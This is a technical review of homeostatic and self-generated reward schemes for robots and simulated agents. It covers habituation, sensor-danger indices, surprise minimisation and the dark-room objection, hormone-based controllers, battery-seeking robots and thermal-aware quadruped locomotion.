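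In *Self-Generation of Reward by Moderate-Based Index for Sensor Inputs*, Kurashige and Nikaido (2015) tested self-generated rewards on a path-planning problem with one participant. Their method evaluated sensor inputs by how easy they were to predict. The participant taught the agent what he or she wanted by interacting with it, and the agent found a route that suited both the participant and the surroundings. In a companion paper from the same year, *Self-Generation of Reward Based on Sensory Irritation Resulted from Interaction*, several participants got a robot to complete a task in a similar way.

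One participant's success shows that such teaching is possible, but little about how long most people would need to learn it. Kurashige and Nikaido acknowledge that their approach shifts effort to the person, describing it as helping a person learn how to interact with the agent. The rule for computing reward can stay the same from task to task because the person supplies the task, much as a demonstrator does in inverse reinforcement learning. In the later experiments, which have no teacher, a hand-set reward for reaching the goal specifies the task instead.

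### Getting used to the heat

Sakamoto and Kurashige tested habituation on a grid where the temperature ranged from 20 °C to 80 °C. They treated the hottest squares as harmful because the heat would raise the robot's internal temperature until something failed. The robot had sensors for temperature, collisions and position, and had to learn a path from a start to a goal. With a fixed adaptation rate, it learned a path through the hot area in eight runs out of ten. During training it had wandered through the heat often enough to raise the threshold, so hot and cool squares came to earn nearly the same reward.

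Their repair makes the adaptation rate depend on the input:

rate = c × (max − μ)/max × (max − |μ − δ|)/max

The first fraction is small for strong inputs. The second is small for inputs far from the threshold, which the robot presumably encounters rarely. In the same test with this rate, all ten runs ended with a path through squares of normal temperature.

The formula slows habituation to heat but doesn't stop it. The table below gives an example for a robot that stays at a reading of 70. It uses Ono and colleagues' constants, with c equal to their fixed rate of 0.001.

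| Threshold | Score of a reading of 70 | Inputs to get there at the fixed rate | Inputs to get there at the variable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 400 | 2,700 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 690 | 4,200 |
| 60 | 0.96 | 1,800 | 8,700 |

A robot that never left the heat would get used to it under either the fixed or the variable rate. The variable rate is a bigger improvement for a robot that moves in and out of the heat, because cool readings lower the threshold faster than hot ones raise it. If the robot divides its time equally between readings of 20 and 70, the fixed rate settles the threshold at 45, where 70 scores 0.64 and no longer counts as a danger. The variable rate settles it at 30, where 70 scores 0.29 and still counts as a danger.

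In a second experiment, Sakamoto and Kurashige let the robot roam a grid with few outside rewards. Hot squares gradually raised the chance that it would become inactive, five times as fast at 80 °C as at 70 °C and ten times as fast as at 60 °C. The robot with the fixed rate visited the safe corner about as often in the last 500 of 2,000 trials as in the first 500. The robot with the variable rate spent more time there and less in the hottest squares. Sakamoto and Kurashige compare where the robots went, not how often they broke down, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about survival.

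They also acknowledge that every reading below the threshold gets practically the same score, so a robot whose threshold is 30 °C has no reason to prefer 10 °C to 25 °C. They say the robot learned a safer path, which may not be the safest one.

### Two dangers that scored better than one

The office robot has several sensors, so a method that scores each one separately must combine the scores. The group had been using a weighted average of all the sensors that signalled danger. Ono and colleagues showed how this goes wrong on a seven-by-nine grid with patches of rough ground and patches of heat. The robot trained with Q-learning for 1,000 trials of at most 200 moves each, with a discount factor of 0.99. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.05 for each move, in addition to the reward computed from its sensors.

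At one junction, the robot could cross ground that was both rough and hot, or ground that was only rough. On the rough and hot route, vibration scored 0.12 and temperature 0.20. On the other, vibration scored 0.09, and no other sensor signalled danger. Averaging the two scores produced a milder figure than the single score, so the route with two dangers earned −0.76 and the route with one earned −0.87. The robot learned the wrong path. At a second junction the averaged rewards happened to favour the route with one danger, by −0.64 to −0.82. (The paper's text describes this second comparison the other way round from its figures.)

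The repair adds up the danger instead of averaging it. For each sensor that signals danger, the shortfall is 1 − M, and the reward is

r = −ln(1 + ρ × sum of the shortfalls)

With ρ = 1, one sensor at its worst gives −0.69, two give −1.10 and three give −1.39. Each further danger lowers the reward by less than the one before, because Ono and colleagues think that a change in danger should be judged relative to the danger already present. The reward is no longer limited to the range −1 to 1. At the first junction, the reward was now −1.02 for two dangers and −0.69 for one, including the penalty for the move, and the robot learned the ideal path.

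As under the old rule, a sensor whose score is just above 0.5 contributes nothing, while one whose score is just below 0.5 contributes a shortfall of about 0.5. That shortfall alone lowers the reward by about 0.4, so a small change in the weather on the grid could change the reward considerably.

Ono and colleagues compared their method with two hand-set rewards. One gave a fixed penalty for rough ground, heat and collisions. The other penalized vibration and temperature in proportion to the reading, as a share of the sensor's range, and combined the sensors with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Robots trained on either reward found the ideal path, and their learning converged slightly sooner than with the self-generated reward. Ono and colleagues accept the small delay because they aim to save design work.

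The proportional reward hardly needs more design work than the self-generated reward. It also computes reward from raw readings, and someone could use it unchanged on another grid. For each sensor, it needs a range and a weight, while the self-generated reward needs a maximum, a steepness, a starting threshold, an adaptation rate and two other constants, plus several constants that the sensors share. This added complexity might help where a fixed scale fails, such as when a sensor is stuck or a steady reading is harmless, but this grid had no such cases.

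### Surprise as a danger and as a chance to learn

The oldest of the three indices, the predictability score, caused the third failure. A prediction error can be large because the input is inherently erratic or because the robot hasn't encountered it often enough to predict it. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the robot avoids unfamiliar ground and never collects the readings it needs to learn to predict what it would sense there.

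Okada and Kurashige tested this with a robot that carried an acceleration sensor on a walled grid with three kinds of ground. Readings varied at random within 0.5 of zero on smooth ground, within 2.5 on medium ground and within 9.5 on rough ground. Training ran for 800 trials, each of which ended at the goal or after 100 actions, and the map changed after trial 400. The shortest route took 19 actions on both maps. With the old predictability score, the number of actions per trial varied early on and then stayed at 100, so the robot was no longer reaching the goal.

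Okada and Kurashige explain that the ground changed at least twice on the way to the goal, and that each change raised the prediction error and made the robot turn back towards the start. The reward formula may be another cause. In a simpler test on a one-dimensional track, the old score was close to 1 on smooth ground and between 0.8 and 1.0 on medium ground. If the other two indices are also high, a robot that paces up and down on smooth ground collects a positive reward on each of its 100 actions, while one that goes straight to the goal collects at most 19 such rewards plus the goal reward. This is close to the dark-room objection to surprise minimisation, that an agent that minimises surprise will stay where nothing happens. A run with a much larger goal reward could help distinguish the two explanations.

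The repair replaces the predictability score with the average of two others. Both use the prediction error D and Δ, the change in a weighted average of recent errors. The curiosity score peaks at moderate values of each:

curiosity = ½ exp(−(|D| − p₁)²/2m²) + ½ exp(−(|Δ| − p₂)²/2m²)

The fear score, which is high when there is little to fear, is

fear = q exp(−(D − Δ)²/m₁) + (1 − q) exp(−(D + Δ)²/m₂)

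Okada and Kurashige give sample constants of 1 for p₁, p₂ and m, 0.75 for q, and 15 for m₁ and m₂. With these constants, perfectly predictable ground (D and Δ both 0) scores 0.61 for curiosity and 1 for fear, an average of 0.80. Slightly unpredictable ground (D and Δ both 1) scores 1.00 and 0.94, an average of 0.97. Very unpredictable ground, with a steady error of 6, scores 0.30 and 0.09, an average of 0.20. The old formula with S = 20 would give the three cases 1.00, 0.95 and 0.17, so the new one ranks slightly unpredictable ground first instead of second and still ranks very unpredictable ground last.

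The fear formula doesn't seem to do everything Okada and Kurashige intend. They want a large error to score low if it is growing, when D and Δ have the same sign, and high if it is shrinking. They report that a large shrinking error scores about 0.25 with their sample constants. With the same constants, the formula can give a large growing error a score of 0.75. A value of q below 0.5 would make the shrinking error score higher than the growing one, as they intend.

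Robots with the new scores still reached the goal, and their routes became short and fairly stable on both maps. Okada and Kurashige also ran a prototype that used only the size of the error and ignored its change. It also learned the route, but the number of actions jumped just after the map changed and again around trial 700. The full version had only one jump, a larger one just after the map changed, and its number of actions had a lower average and spread. Most of the gain over the old method therefore came from rewarding moderate errors, and tracking their change added a smaller improvement. The setup lists ten runs per method, but the results are averages of five.

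*Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) describes novelty models in which the curiosity bonus is directly proportional to the prediction error. Such a bonus would draw Okada and Kurashige's robot to the roughest ground, which stays unpredictable however long the robot practises there. Jürgen Schmidhuber dealt with this problem by rewarding progress in prediction instead, in work that *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) calls pioneering. The 2025 curiosity score is related, but it uses the size of the change in error, whether the error rises or falls.

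### Objections from the reviewers

The journal published the peer reviews of Okada and Kurashige's paper with the authors' replies. One reviewer praised the distinction between novelty that comes from too little learning and unpredictability in the world itself, but found the formulas "somewhat ad hoc" and asked for tests that removed parts of them one at a time. This reviewer also doubted that results from a small discrete grid would carry over to harder problems. The other reviewer objected that the comparison covered only the group's earlier method and that no one could reproduce the results without the code.

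Both reviewers wanted a comparison with two standard curiosity methods. The intrinsic curiosity module rewards a robot when its learned model wrongly predicts what its actions will do. Random network distillation trains one neural network to copy the outputs of another that never changes, and treats a poor copy as a sign that the robot is somewhere new. Okada and Kurashige agreed that the comparison was important but replied that the results "will not be ready in time", and listed it as future work. They gave the same answer about testing the formulas with parts removed. They added numerical examples and more details of the settings. They responded to the request for code and data by uploading rewards and Q-values for each trial, and explained that the files of sensor readings were too large.

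The old method is a weak baseline because it never settled on a 19-action route, which a robot with only a goal reward and some random exploration might well have found. Okada and Kurashige didn't test such a robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new scores help the robot or merely do less harm than the old method.

The group's larger claim is that its reward doesn't depend on the task or the environment. The 2025 experiment comes closest to testing this, but it changed the map while keeping the same sensor, three kinds of ground and type of task. Ono and colleagues say that their simulated readings differ from real ones and that many constants still have to be set by hand for each sensor. They want to automate that step, or at least find guidelines for it, and to repeat the work with real sensors in a real environment.

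## Simulated bodies trained to keep their internal state stable

The robots in the grid experiments chose from a few moves, each of which took them to the next square. A robot with legs has to set a torque, or twisting force, at every joint many times a second, and most combinations of torques leave it twitching on the floor. A reward computed only from the robot's internal state hardly changes as its gait improves, and rises sharply only when the robot reaches something it needs.

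Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) point out in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* that, until recently, work on homeostatic reinforcement learning had been limited to small problems. Ashby's homeostat couldn't handle larger problems either, because it searched for its settings at random. In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, Yoshida (2018) restated the homeostat's objective as maximising the probability of surviving many steps, a probability that a learning algorithm can increase gradually. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, the 2018 agents could learn from images but still chose from a fixed set of actions.

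### The neural homeostat

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) trained a "neural homeostat", a neural network that controls a simulated body's motors continuously instead of choosing from a fixed set of actions. It learns from rewards computed from the state of that body. They describe the complexity of the reward as "outsourced" to the body and its surroundings. The reward formula stays short, and the body's internal dynamics and the position of the food determine which behaviour it favours.

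They also compared several rewards from earlier studies, and the fall in drive from one step to the next worked best, probably in part because of how simulated runs end. An alternative is to penalise the agent at every step by its current drive. The theory showed that the two rewards favour the same policy over an endless run, but a simulated run stops when the agent dies. Suppose an agent can't yet find food, its drive is stuck at 0.5, death comes at a drive of 1, and γ is 0.99. If the penalty at each step is the current drive, the discounted penalties for staying alive total 50, while dying at the next step brings a penalty of 1, so the agent does better to die. If the reward is the fall in drive, staying alive earns 0 and dying earns −0.5, so the agent has no reason to end its run early.

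Rewarding the fall in drive is also better timed, because a meal produces one large positive reward just after the movements that led to it. With the other reward, the same meal makes thousands of later penalties slightly smaller, and the learner has to link that change to those movements.

### Walking as a by-product

The same four researchers followed this with a longer study in the journal *Neural Networks*, *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), which combined continuous movement with camera images and other senses. The agent received no reward for movement. Yoshida and colleagues explain in their review that it learned to move its whole body as a side effect of regulating its internal state, because a hungry body can't restore itself from the inside and has to travel to food. Besides walking, such training has produced navigation and foraging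 that depends on the body's condition, according to *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024).

Their own experiment illustrates how little the reward contains. A four-legged body with eight motorised joints lives in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. Twenty times a second, its network receives 69 numbers and outputs eight torques. Of these inputs, 27 describe the body's posture and joints, 40 come from range finders for the two kinds of food, and only two are interoceptive, the levels of a "red" and a "blue" nutrient. The range finders divide the surroundings into 20 sectors and report the nearest ball of each colour within 5 metres, with a ball 1 metre away giving a reading of 0.8.

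Each nutrient has a set point of 0, and the agent dies if either level goes above 1 or below −1. Both levels fall by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball adds 0.1 to the nutrient matching its colour. An agent that starts at the set point and never eats starves after about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes. One ball makes up for 33 seconds of this decline. A run ends after 50 minutes if the agent is still alive, and keeping both levels steady for that long takes about 90 balls of each colour.

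The homeostatic part of the reward is 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set points. For an agent with enough blue nutrient, the same red ball is worth very different amounts:

| Red level before eating | Reward for one red ball |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | 15 |
| −0.5 | 9 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −11 |

The experimenters also subtract small penalties for tilting the torso and for torque, which they include to make training easier. A torque of 1 on all eight joints reduces the reward by 0.004 per step, or 2.7 over the 33 seconds that a ball lasts. That is more than the agent gains from a ball when it is only slightly hungry. So the reward doesn't come purely from the two nutrients. It has no term for forward speed or the rhythm of the legs, but the experimenters did decide that this body should stay upright and use little torque.

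They trained the simulated animal with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for continuous control. PPO collects a batch of experience, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than a second network had predicted, and limits how far each update can change the policy. Training took 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps each, for a total of up to 150 million steps, or about 87 days of simulated time.

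### How an invented metabolism shapes appetite

To study conflicting needs, nutritional biologists give an animal a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients and measure whether it overeats one nutrient, goes short of the other, or settles somewhere between. Yoshida and colleagues ran the same test on their simulated animals. They trained agents with the same reward and learning settings but three different metabolisms, then stopped all learning and filled the arena with balls that all had the same nutrient mix. They varied this mix between tests, from 20% to 80% red nutrient.

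In one metabolism the two nutrients drained independently, and the agents ended up as close as they could to their usual intake of both. When a surplus of one nutrient could cover a shortage of the other, they missed the two targets by about equal amounts. When one nutrient never changed, they ate for the other alone. Biologists have observed all three patterns in locusts. During training, agents with independent nutrients chose the colour of food that supplied the nutrient they were short of, while agents that could substitute one nutrient for the other ate only when they were short of both.

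The first group strayed from the expected pattern when the food was mostly red. Half the balls still looked blue but now had the same content as the others. The researchers suspect that agents short of blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do in training, and so took in more and more red nutrient. The reward would have penalised this, but the agents were no longer learning from it.

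In another experiment, the researchers gave the two nutrients different weights in the drive, up to 16 to 1 in favour of blue. As the weight on red fell, the agents regulated red less closely and behaved more like animals that eat for one nutrient alone. The researchers see this as a way to design a robot's long-term habits. Unequal weights can also separate reward from survival. At 16 to 1, a fatal shortage of red adds no more to the drive than a blue level a quarter of the way to its own fatal limit. The researchers' curves describe only the agents that survived, and they leave out food mixtures on which fewer than ten of the 20 agents lasted the 8,000 steps of the test.

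### Scarcity, planning and memory

In *Hedonic Value* (Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, 2013), the agent has levels of nutrition, stamina and restlessness. It already knows how to walk, and it wanders until it meets an object, then chooses a behaviour that the object allows, such as eating. The reward for that behaviour depends on both the agent's internal state and how easily it can find the resource, so food is worth more where it is rare. The agents learned faster and settled into more stable cycles of behaviour when their reward took availability into account. With a reward based on squared distance, scarcity doesn't change the reward for a single meal, but it does change how much future reward the agent can expect from walking towards one.

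Training agents to keep their internal state stable may be enough to produce planning. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that simulated agents penalized for homeostatic errors and for movement stocked up when resources were sparse, even though their reward contained no term for saving.

Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, suggest that curiosity could develop from the need to stay alive. They object that researchers who build curious agents simply write in a rule such as "novelty is good". Their proposal draws on meta-learning, in which an agent with a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) trains on many varied tasks and learns to adapt to new ones without further changes to its weights. Such a network usually needs its latest observation, action and reward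 as inputs. A homeostatic agent already gets equivalents from its outward senses, its sense of its own movement and its interoception, since its reward is a function of its internal readings. Adding recurrence might therefore be enough for the agent to form an implicit model of its world and learn to explore it.

Horibe and Yoshida offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiments, though Yoshida (2025) has since begun to test it on a simple gambling task with changing odds. Their objection to hand-written curiosity also applies in part to their own agent, because a designer who writes "a charge of 80% is good" has also written in a motive, though a more basic one.

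*EVAAA* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a three-dimensional survival world as a public benchmark for such ideas. According to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a 2026 research announcement, EVAAA's agents have to regulate satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage among predators, obstacles and changes between day and night. Training has four levels of difficulty, and separate tests use conditions the agents haven't met. Including damage is useful for robotics because a robot may have to decide whether to risk damaging its casing to recharge its battery.

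### Surprise minimisation

All these agents have internal variables that a designer has named and given set points. Surprise minimisation, which comes from a related tradition that also draws on Ashby, doesn't require a designer to name variables or choose set points. A reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, in comments eLife published with it, urged them to discuss both Ashby's work and the many studies that explain homeostasis through prediction.

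Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned the idea into a practical method. As the agent acts, it fits a probability model to the observations it has received so far. Its reward is then

r = log p(current observation | past observations)

The method alternates between updating the model and improving the policy. The same observation can earn different rewards as the model changes, so the agent needs some record of the model among its inputs. The habituating robots in the grid experiments lacked this record.

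Berseth and colleagues report that agents trained this way, with no reward for the task itself, learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and escape enemies in a maze. In Tetris, clearing rows keeps the board looking much as it did before, whereas a neglected board fills up and keeps taking on shapes the agent hasn't seen. A humanoid that keeps its balance likewise avoids the unusual sensations of a fall. Adding the same reward to an ordinary task reward could also speed up learning.

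*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a surprise-minimising reward to an energy reward in a simulation of energy use. The total reward was the energy reward plus α times the surprise reward, and α worked best at about 0.12. Energy use was more regular than with the energy reward alone, and the final policy produced a more stable environment. Steady consumption is part of what an energy manager wants, so the task suits surprise minimisation. The result gives little support to replacing task rewards with surprise minimisation, because the experimenters needed a task reward both to train the agent and to choose α.

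### The dark room

The dark-room objection is that an agent rewarded for predictable inputs will settle where nothing happens. It applies even if the agent learns its model from experience. Suppose the office robot has taken 100 battery readings with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and it fits a normal distribution to everything it has recorded. It then lets the charge fall to 20% and switches to a standby mode that holds the charge there.

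| Readings taken at 20% | Mean of the model | Standard deviation | Reward for another reading of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 10 | −15.7 |
| 100 | 45 | 26 | −4.6 |
| 900 | 25 | 15 | −3.7 |
| 9,900 | 20.5 | 5 | −2.5 |

In normal operation, the robot's reward averaged about −3.7 per reading. On standby, its reward is lower at first, matches that average after 900 readings, and then exceeds it, because a constant input is easier to predict than the readings from a working battery. An agent that discounts the future steeply might never choose standby because of the low initial reward, but one that gives more weight to later rewards would.

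Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the free-energy principle, has replied with colleagues that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Evolution has given animals bodies and brains that expect food, warmth and company, so a dark room soon becomes very surprising to an animal that gets hungry there. This is a good answer for animals, but a robot's designer has to build in the expectations and prevent experience from overwriting them. If the robot permanently expects a charge of around 80%, with a normal distribution, its surprise is the squared distance from 80% plus a constant. The designer has then brought back the set point and the drive that surprise minimisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

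Berseth and colleagues can't rely on that answer, because their agent learns its expectations as it goes. They argue instead that in an unstable world, disruption comes whether or not the agent acts, so it has to work to keep its surroundings orderly. For example, blocks keep falling in Tetris, and enemies come to a player who stands still.

The experiments support this for the worlds they used, all of which contain some source of disorder that the agent can resist. They don't answer the dark-room objection for a world where the agent can find a place that is already quiet. In the maze, the agent should go where there are no enemies, so the dark room happens to be the right solution. Okada and Kurashige's grid was calmer, probably more like an office at night than Doom is, and the robot that scored predictable readings highly stopped reaching its goal.

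If a robot has a camera and its model treats each input separately, a 64-by-64-pixel image contributes 4,096 terms to the reward, while the battery gauge contributes one. The robot may therefore learn to face a blank wall long before it learns to recharge. An engineer could give the gauge more weight, but that would mean naming battery charge as an essential variable after all.

### Free meals and free deaths

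The bodies in these experiments obey the laws of mechanics fairly closely, but the researchers made up their physiology. In the study with red and blue food, the nutrients are hypothetical and drain at the same rate whether the animal gallops or lies down. Effort matters only through a hand-set torque penalty. A real robot's battery drains faster when its motors work harder, and it takes far longer to charge than a simulated animal takes to eat. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated metabolism may be too unrealistic, and mention that in real animals a shortage of one nutrient can prevent the body from using another.

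Such choices affect the results. Agents with the same reward but three different metabolisms learned to eat in three different ways. In Cos and colleagues' model, levels decay exponentially, so an agent loses a large store faster than a small one and gains less from stocking up than it would with a constant drain. An engineer therefore can't assume that a foraging policy from one of these simulations suits a particular battery. The simulations do show that, with enough practice, a simulated animal can learn to walk to the food it lacks even when its reward has no term for walking.

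Training involves many deaths. An agent that never eats starves about 45 times in a single training round of 300,000 steps, and the simulator replaces it each time. Death ends the run and its rewards, but the next agent keeps everything the last one learned. A company with one office robot can't train it this way. To model how animals adapt to new foods, Yoshida and colleagues suggest first training agents in a general environment, then letting a single agent continue learning in a new one. With a physical robot, this approach would confine most fatal mistakes to the simulator, but the robot would still have to survive any differences between its real body and the simulated one.

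## Physical robots that judge their own condition

Robots recharged themselves long before anyone trained one to do it. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small three-wheeled "tortoises" in Bristol, each with a light sensor, a touch contact and two vacuum tubes. A tortoise steered towards moderate light and away from bright light. Its hutch held a charger and a bright lamp, which repelled it while its battery was full. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the tortoise responded to the lamp as moderate light and drove in to recharge. Walter had wired in this behaviour, so the tortoise needed no reward and did not learn from recharging.

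### WAMOEBA and its hormones

In the 1990s Tetsuya Ogata and Shigeki Sugano at Waseda University in Tokyo built robots that monitored their own condition in much more detail. They wanted a robot whose displays of emotion came from the state of its body, the way a nervous person sweats. Their WAMOEBA-1R (1997) scored its self-preservation and showed people the result as a colour. Its successor, WAMOEBA-2, had internal sensors for battery voltage, battery current, circuit temperature and motor temperature.

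According to Waseda University's project page, *WAMOEBA Group*, each sensor had its own fuzzy evaluation function, which gave a degree of danger instead of a yes or no, based on the reading and its rate of change. A warm motor that is still heating up can therefore get a higher danger score than a slightly hotter one that is cooling. For battery voltage, the score was low near full charge and rose sharply as the voltage approached the minimum that the onboard computer needed. It also rose above full charge, because overcharging is dangerous. The strength formula in the grid experiments counts every high reading as a threat, so it couldn't have scored a battery this way.

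The robot's overall evaluation was the worst of its scores. If the motors score 0.8 and the battery 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, the overall evaluation is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 if the circuits heat up to 0.7. A second danger can never improve the evaluation, as it did under the averaging rule that Ono and colleagues had to replace, but a lesser one doesn't worsen it either. This would be awkward if the robot were rewarded for lowering the overall evaluation. With the motors at 0.8 and the battery at 0.7, it would earn nothing for recharging until the motors had cooled.

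WAMOEBA-2 used the evaluation to set four "hormone parameters" (R-endorphin, R-adrenaline, R-noradrenaline and R-dopamine), not as a reward. The parameters rose in response to the evaluation and its changes, then decayed. High R-endorphin raised the pitch of the robot's voice, and R-adrenaline made its cooling fan spin faster. *Emotional Communication between Humans and the Autonomous Robot WAMOEBA-2* (Ogata and Sugano, 2000) adds that the hormones adjusted motor output and sensor gain. If the motors grew hot while the robot was exploring, it reduced their activity and sent the spare current to the fan, so that it seemed tired and sweaty to an onlooker.

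This hormone system adjusts behaviour more than it trains a policy. The designers found the movement parameters by trial and error, and the link from heat to fan was fixed. If the fan broke, the robot would keep sending current to it, because the system doesn't measure whether its response helped. Ashby's homeostat sensed far less, but it would have tried another setting.

The published test of WAMOEBA-2 also concerned its effect on people. Ogata and Sugano surveyed 126 visitors to a Tokyo robot exhibition in 1997 and concluded that the robot came across as friendly. For WAMOEBA-3, from 2002, the group evolved the movement parameters, using people's ratings to choose which ones to keep. The ratings rose for the first few hours and then fell, because the raters got tired and bored and began to mark down movements they had liked earlier. The group partly solved this by not showing them nearly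 identical movements.

### A real robot with an invented body

*A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots* (Lones, Lewis and Cañamero, 2017) tested whether artificial hormones help a robot stay within its limits. The robot was a Koala, a wheeled model with 16 infrared sensors, plus an added webcam and laptop. It drove around a walled arena two metres square with coloured balls in it.

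The robot had real wheels and real collisions, but its essential variables were numbers in a program. Energy started at 100 and fell by one unit a second, and the robot restored it by coming within 2 cm of a pink ball. Health fell whenever an infrared sensor detected contact, and one sensor pressed against a wall could bring it to 0 in about six seconds. Blue balls restored health. Temperature rose with wheel speed and with a simulated climate. The robot "died", and the run ended, if energy or health reached 0 or temperature reached 100.

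Lones and colleagues compared three controllers. The basic one turned each shortage directly into a tendency to approach the right ball. The second released a hormone for each variable in proportion to its error, and the hormones lingered for a while. A fourth hormone rose with the robot's needs in general and made it drive faster and take less notice of obstacles. The third controller also changed how strongly the robot responded to each hormone:

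sensitivity ← sensitivity × hormone level / σ

Here σ is a constant. A hormone level above σ raises the sensitivity, and a level below σ lowers it. Lones and colleagues call this epigenetic, after the biological processes by which experience changes how strongly genes are expressed. In each of the six environments they tested, the third controller developed a different habit:

| Environment | What the robot with changing sensitivity did |
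|---|---|
| Easy access to both kinds of ball | Stayed beside the energy balls |
| Light objects in the way | Restored its health, then pushed through at speed |
| Balls that moved | Waited for one to come close, then chased it for about four seconds |
| Alternating heat and cold | Stocked up in the cold and lay still in the heat, or stayed near the energy |
| One resource scarce | Gave priority to the scarce one |
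| Energy available only briefly | Went to it promptly, even when short of health |

The robots without adaptive hormone sensitivity often failed. Among the movable objects, the basic robot died in all ten runs and the robot with fixed hormone sensitivity died in three. With moving balls, the basic robot caught its target in 13% of chases, compared with 72% for the fixed-sensitivity robot and 87% for the adaptive robot. When energy appeared only briefly, the basic robot died in all 15 runs, the fixed-sensitivity robot in seven and the adaptive robot in one.

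The rule made the Koala robot more sensitive to whatever had been going wrong, which is the opposite of habituation. This is probably safer for a variable the robot's survival depends on, but it also makes early experience hard to undo. In the alternating climate, robots that lost health in the first few cycles came to lie dormant in the heat, while those that didn't stayed by the energy source. Later gains or losses of health made no difference. The formula may explain this, since it repeatedly multiplies the sensitivity and has no set point to return it to.

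Lones and colleagues stress that they programmed no specific behaviours such as pushing or hibernating, but they did decide which ball served which need, which hormone affected which drive and how the wheels responded. The robot adjusted the strength of these connections during its ten-minute life, without using a reward function or estimating what its actions would lead to. The experiment is good evidence that a few internal variables can produce varied and useful behaviour in a real machine, but it doesn't test whether a robot can learn from a reward based on those variables.

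### Learning to find a battery

The Cyber Rodents learned from reward. Kenji Doya, who led the project at the ATR laboratories in Japan, describes wheeled robots 22 cm long with a wide-angle camera, infrared distance sensors, gyroscopes and accelerometers. Each had a magnetic jaw that latched onto battery packs so it could recharge. The packs lay at random positions on the floor, and a robot received a reward when it caught one and recharged.

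At first a Cyber Rodent sent random commands to its wheels. It gradually associated the rewards with the sensor readings and movements that came before them, until it could drive straight to the nearest battery pack. Its onboard computers were powerful enough for it to learn without outside help. Doya's group used simulated evolution to tune settings such as learning speed, then confirmed on the physical robots that the tuned settings helped.

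The reward was simpler than drive reduction. As Doya describes it, the robot earned the reward for catching a battery pack and recharging, and he doesn't mention how empty the battery was. Under that rule, a robot with a nearly full battery has as much reason to catch a pack as one that is almost out of power. The group also scored the robots by how many packs they caught, which isn't quite the same as how long they could keep running. Doya didn't expect the robots to be of practical use soon and saw them as a way to study how minds and emotions work.

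*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes a group of studies in which robots that interact with people aimed to keep their own well-being as high as possible. Each need produces no motivation until it passes an activation level. Above that level, the motivation equals the need plus a contribution from nearby stimuli. With an activation level of 10, a need of 8 produces no motivation, while a need of 12 with a nearby stimulus worth 5 produces a motivation of 17. The robot can therefore ignore small shortages and do other things, as an office robot would have to do between charges.

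Learning from such needs is less common than acting on them directly. Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, reviewed earlier agents and robots with homeostatic needs and found that most used them to adjust emotions or select the next action. Cynthia Breazeal's robots, for instance, had drives for company and stimulation, which they expressed to the person in front of them. Berto and colleagues rewarded their own agent for reducing its drives, and in some versions also for pleasure, but the agent was an abstract simulation of a mobile robot.

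### Why heat is hard to learn from

When a walking robot carries a load on its back, motor temperature may be the first essential variable to reach its limit, before battery charge. An electric motor produces heat in proportion to the square of its torque, and this heat can build up in one knee while the other joints stay cool. If the knee motor gets too hot, the robot shuts down to protect it.

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, worked with a Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. They gave its policy the temperatures of all twelve leg motors and added a temperature penalty to eleven hand-set terms for walking. For each motor the penalty is

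max(0, heating rate − c × (60 °C − temperature))

where c is a constant and the formula treats temperatures below 55 °C as 55 °C and those above 65 °C as 65 °C. The closer a motor gets to 60 °C, the more slowly it may heat up, and at 60 °C any further heating costs reward.

The policy trained on 8,192 simulated robots at once, in episodes of 20 seconds. A motor barely warms up in that time, so many episodes started with the motors already near or above their temperature limit. The finished policy was then tested on the real robot, walking at 1 metre per second with a 3 kg load. With a policy trained without the penalty, the robot stopped after about 7 minutes because its front-left knee had overheated. With the new policy, it walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. In simulation, the new policy made the robot stand taller and pitch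 its body more steeply, so the same torque supported more weight. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the tests took place outdoors and the motors started at different temperatures.

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, argue that temperature and its rate of change both make poor rewards. Temperature responds too slowly. They calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat in a motor raises its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds. At 50 decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the learner looks about two seconds ahead, and in that time the extra heat warms the motor by about a twentieth of a degree. The rate of heating responds sooner, but it depends on the starting temperature, so the same bad gait heats a cold motor quickly and hardly heats one close to its final temperature.

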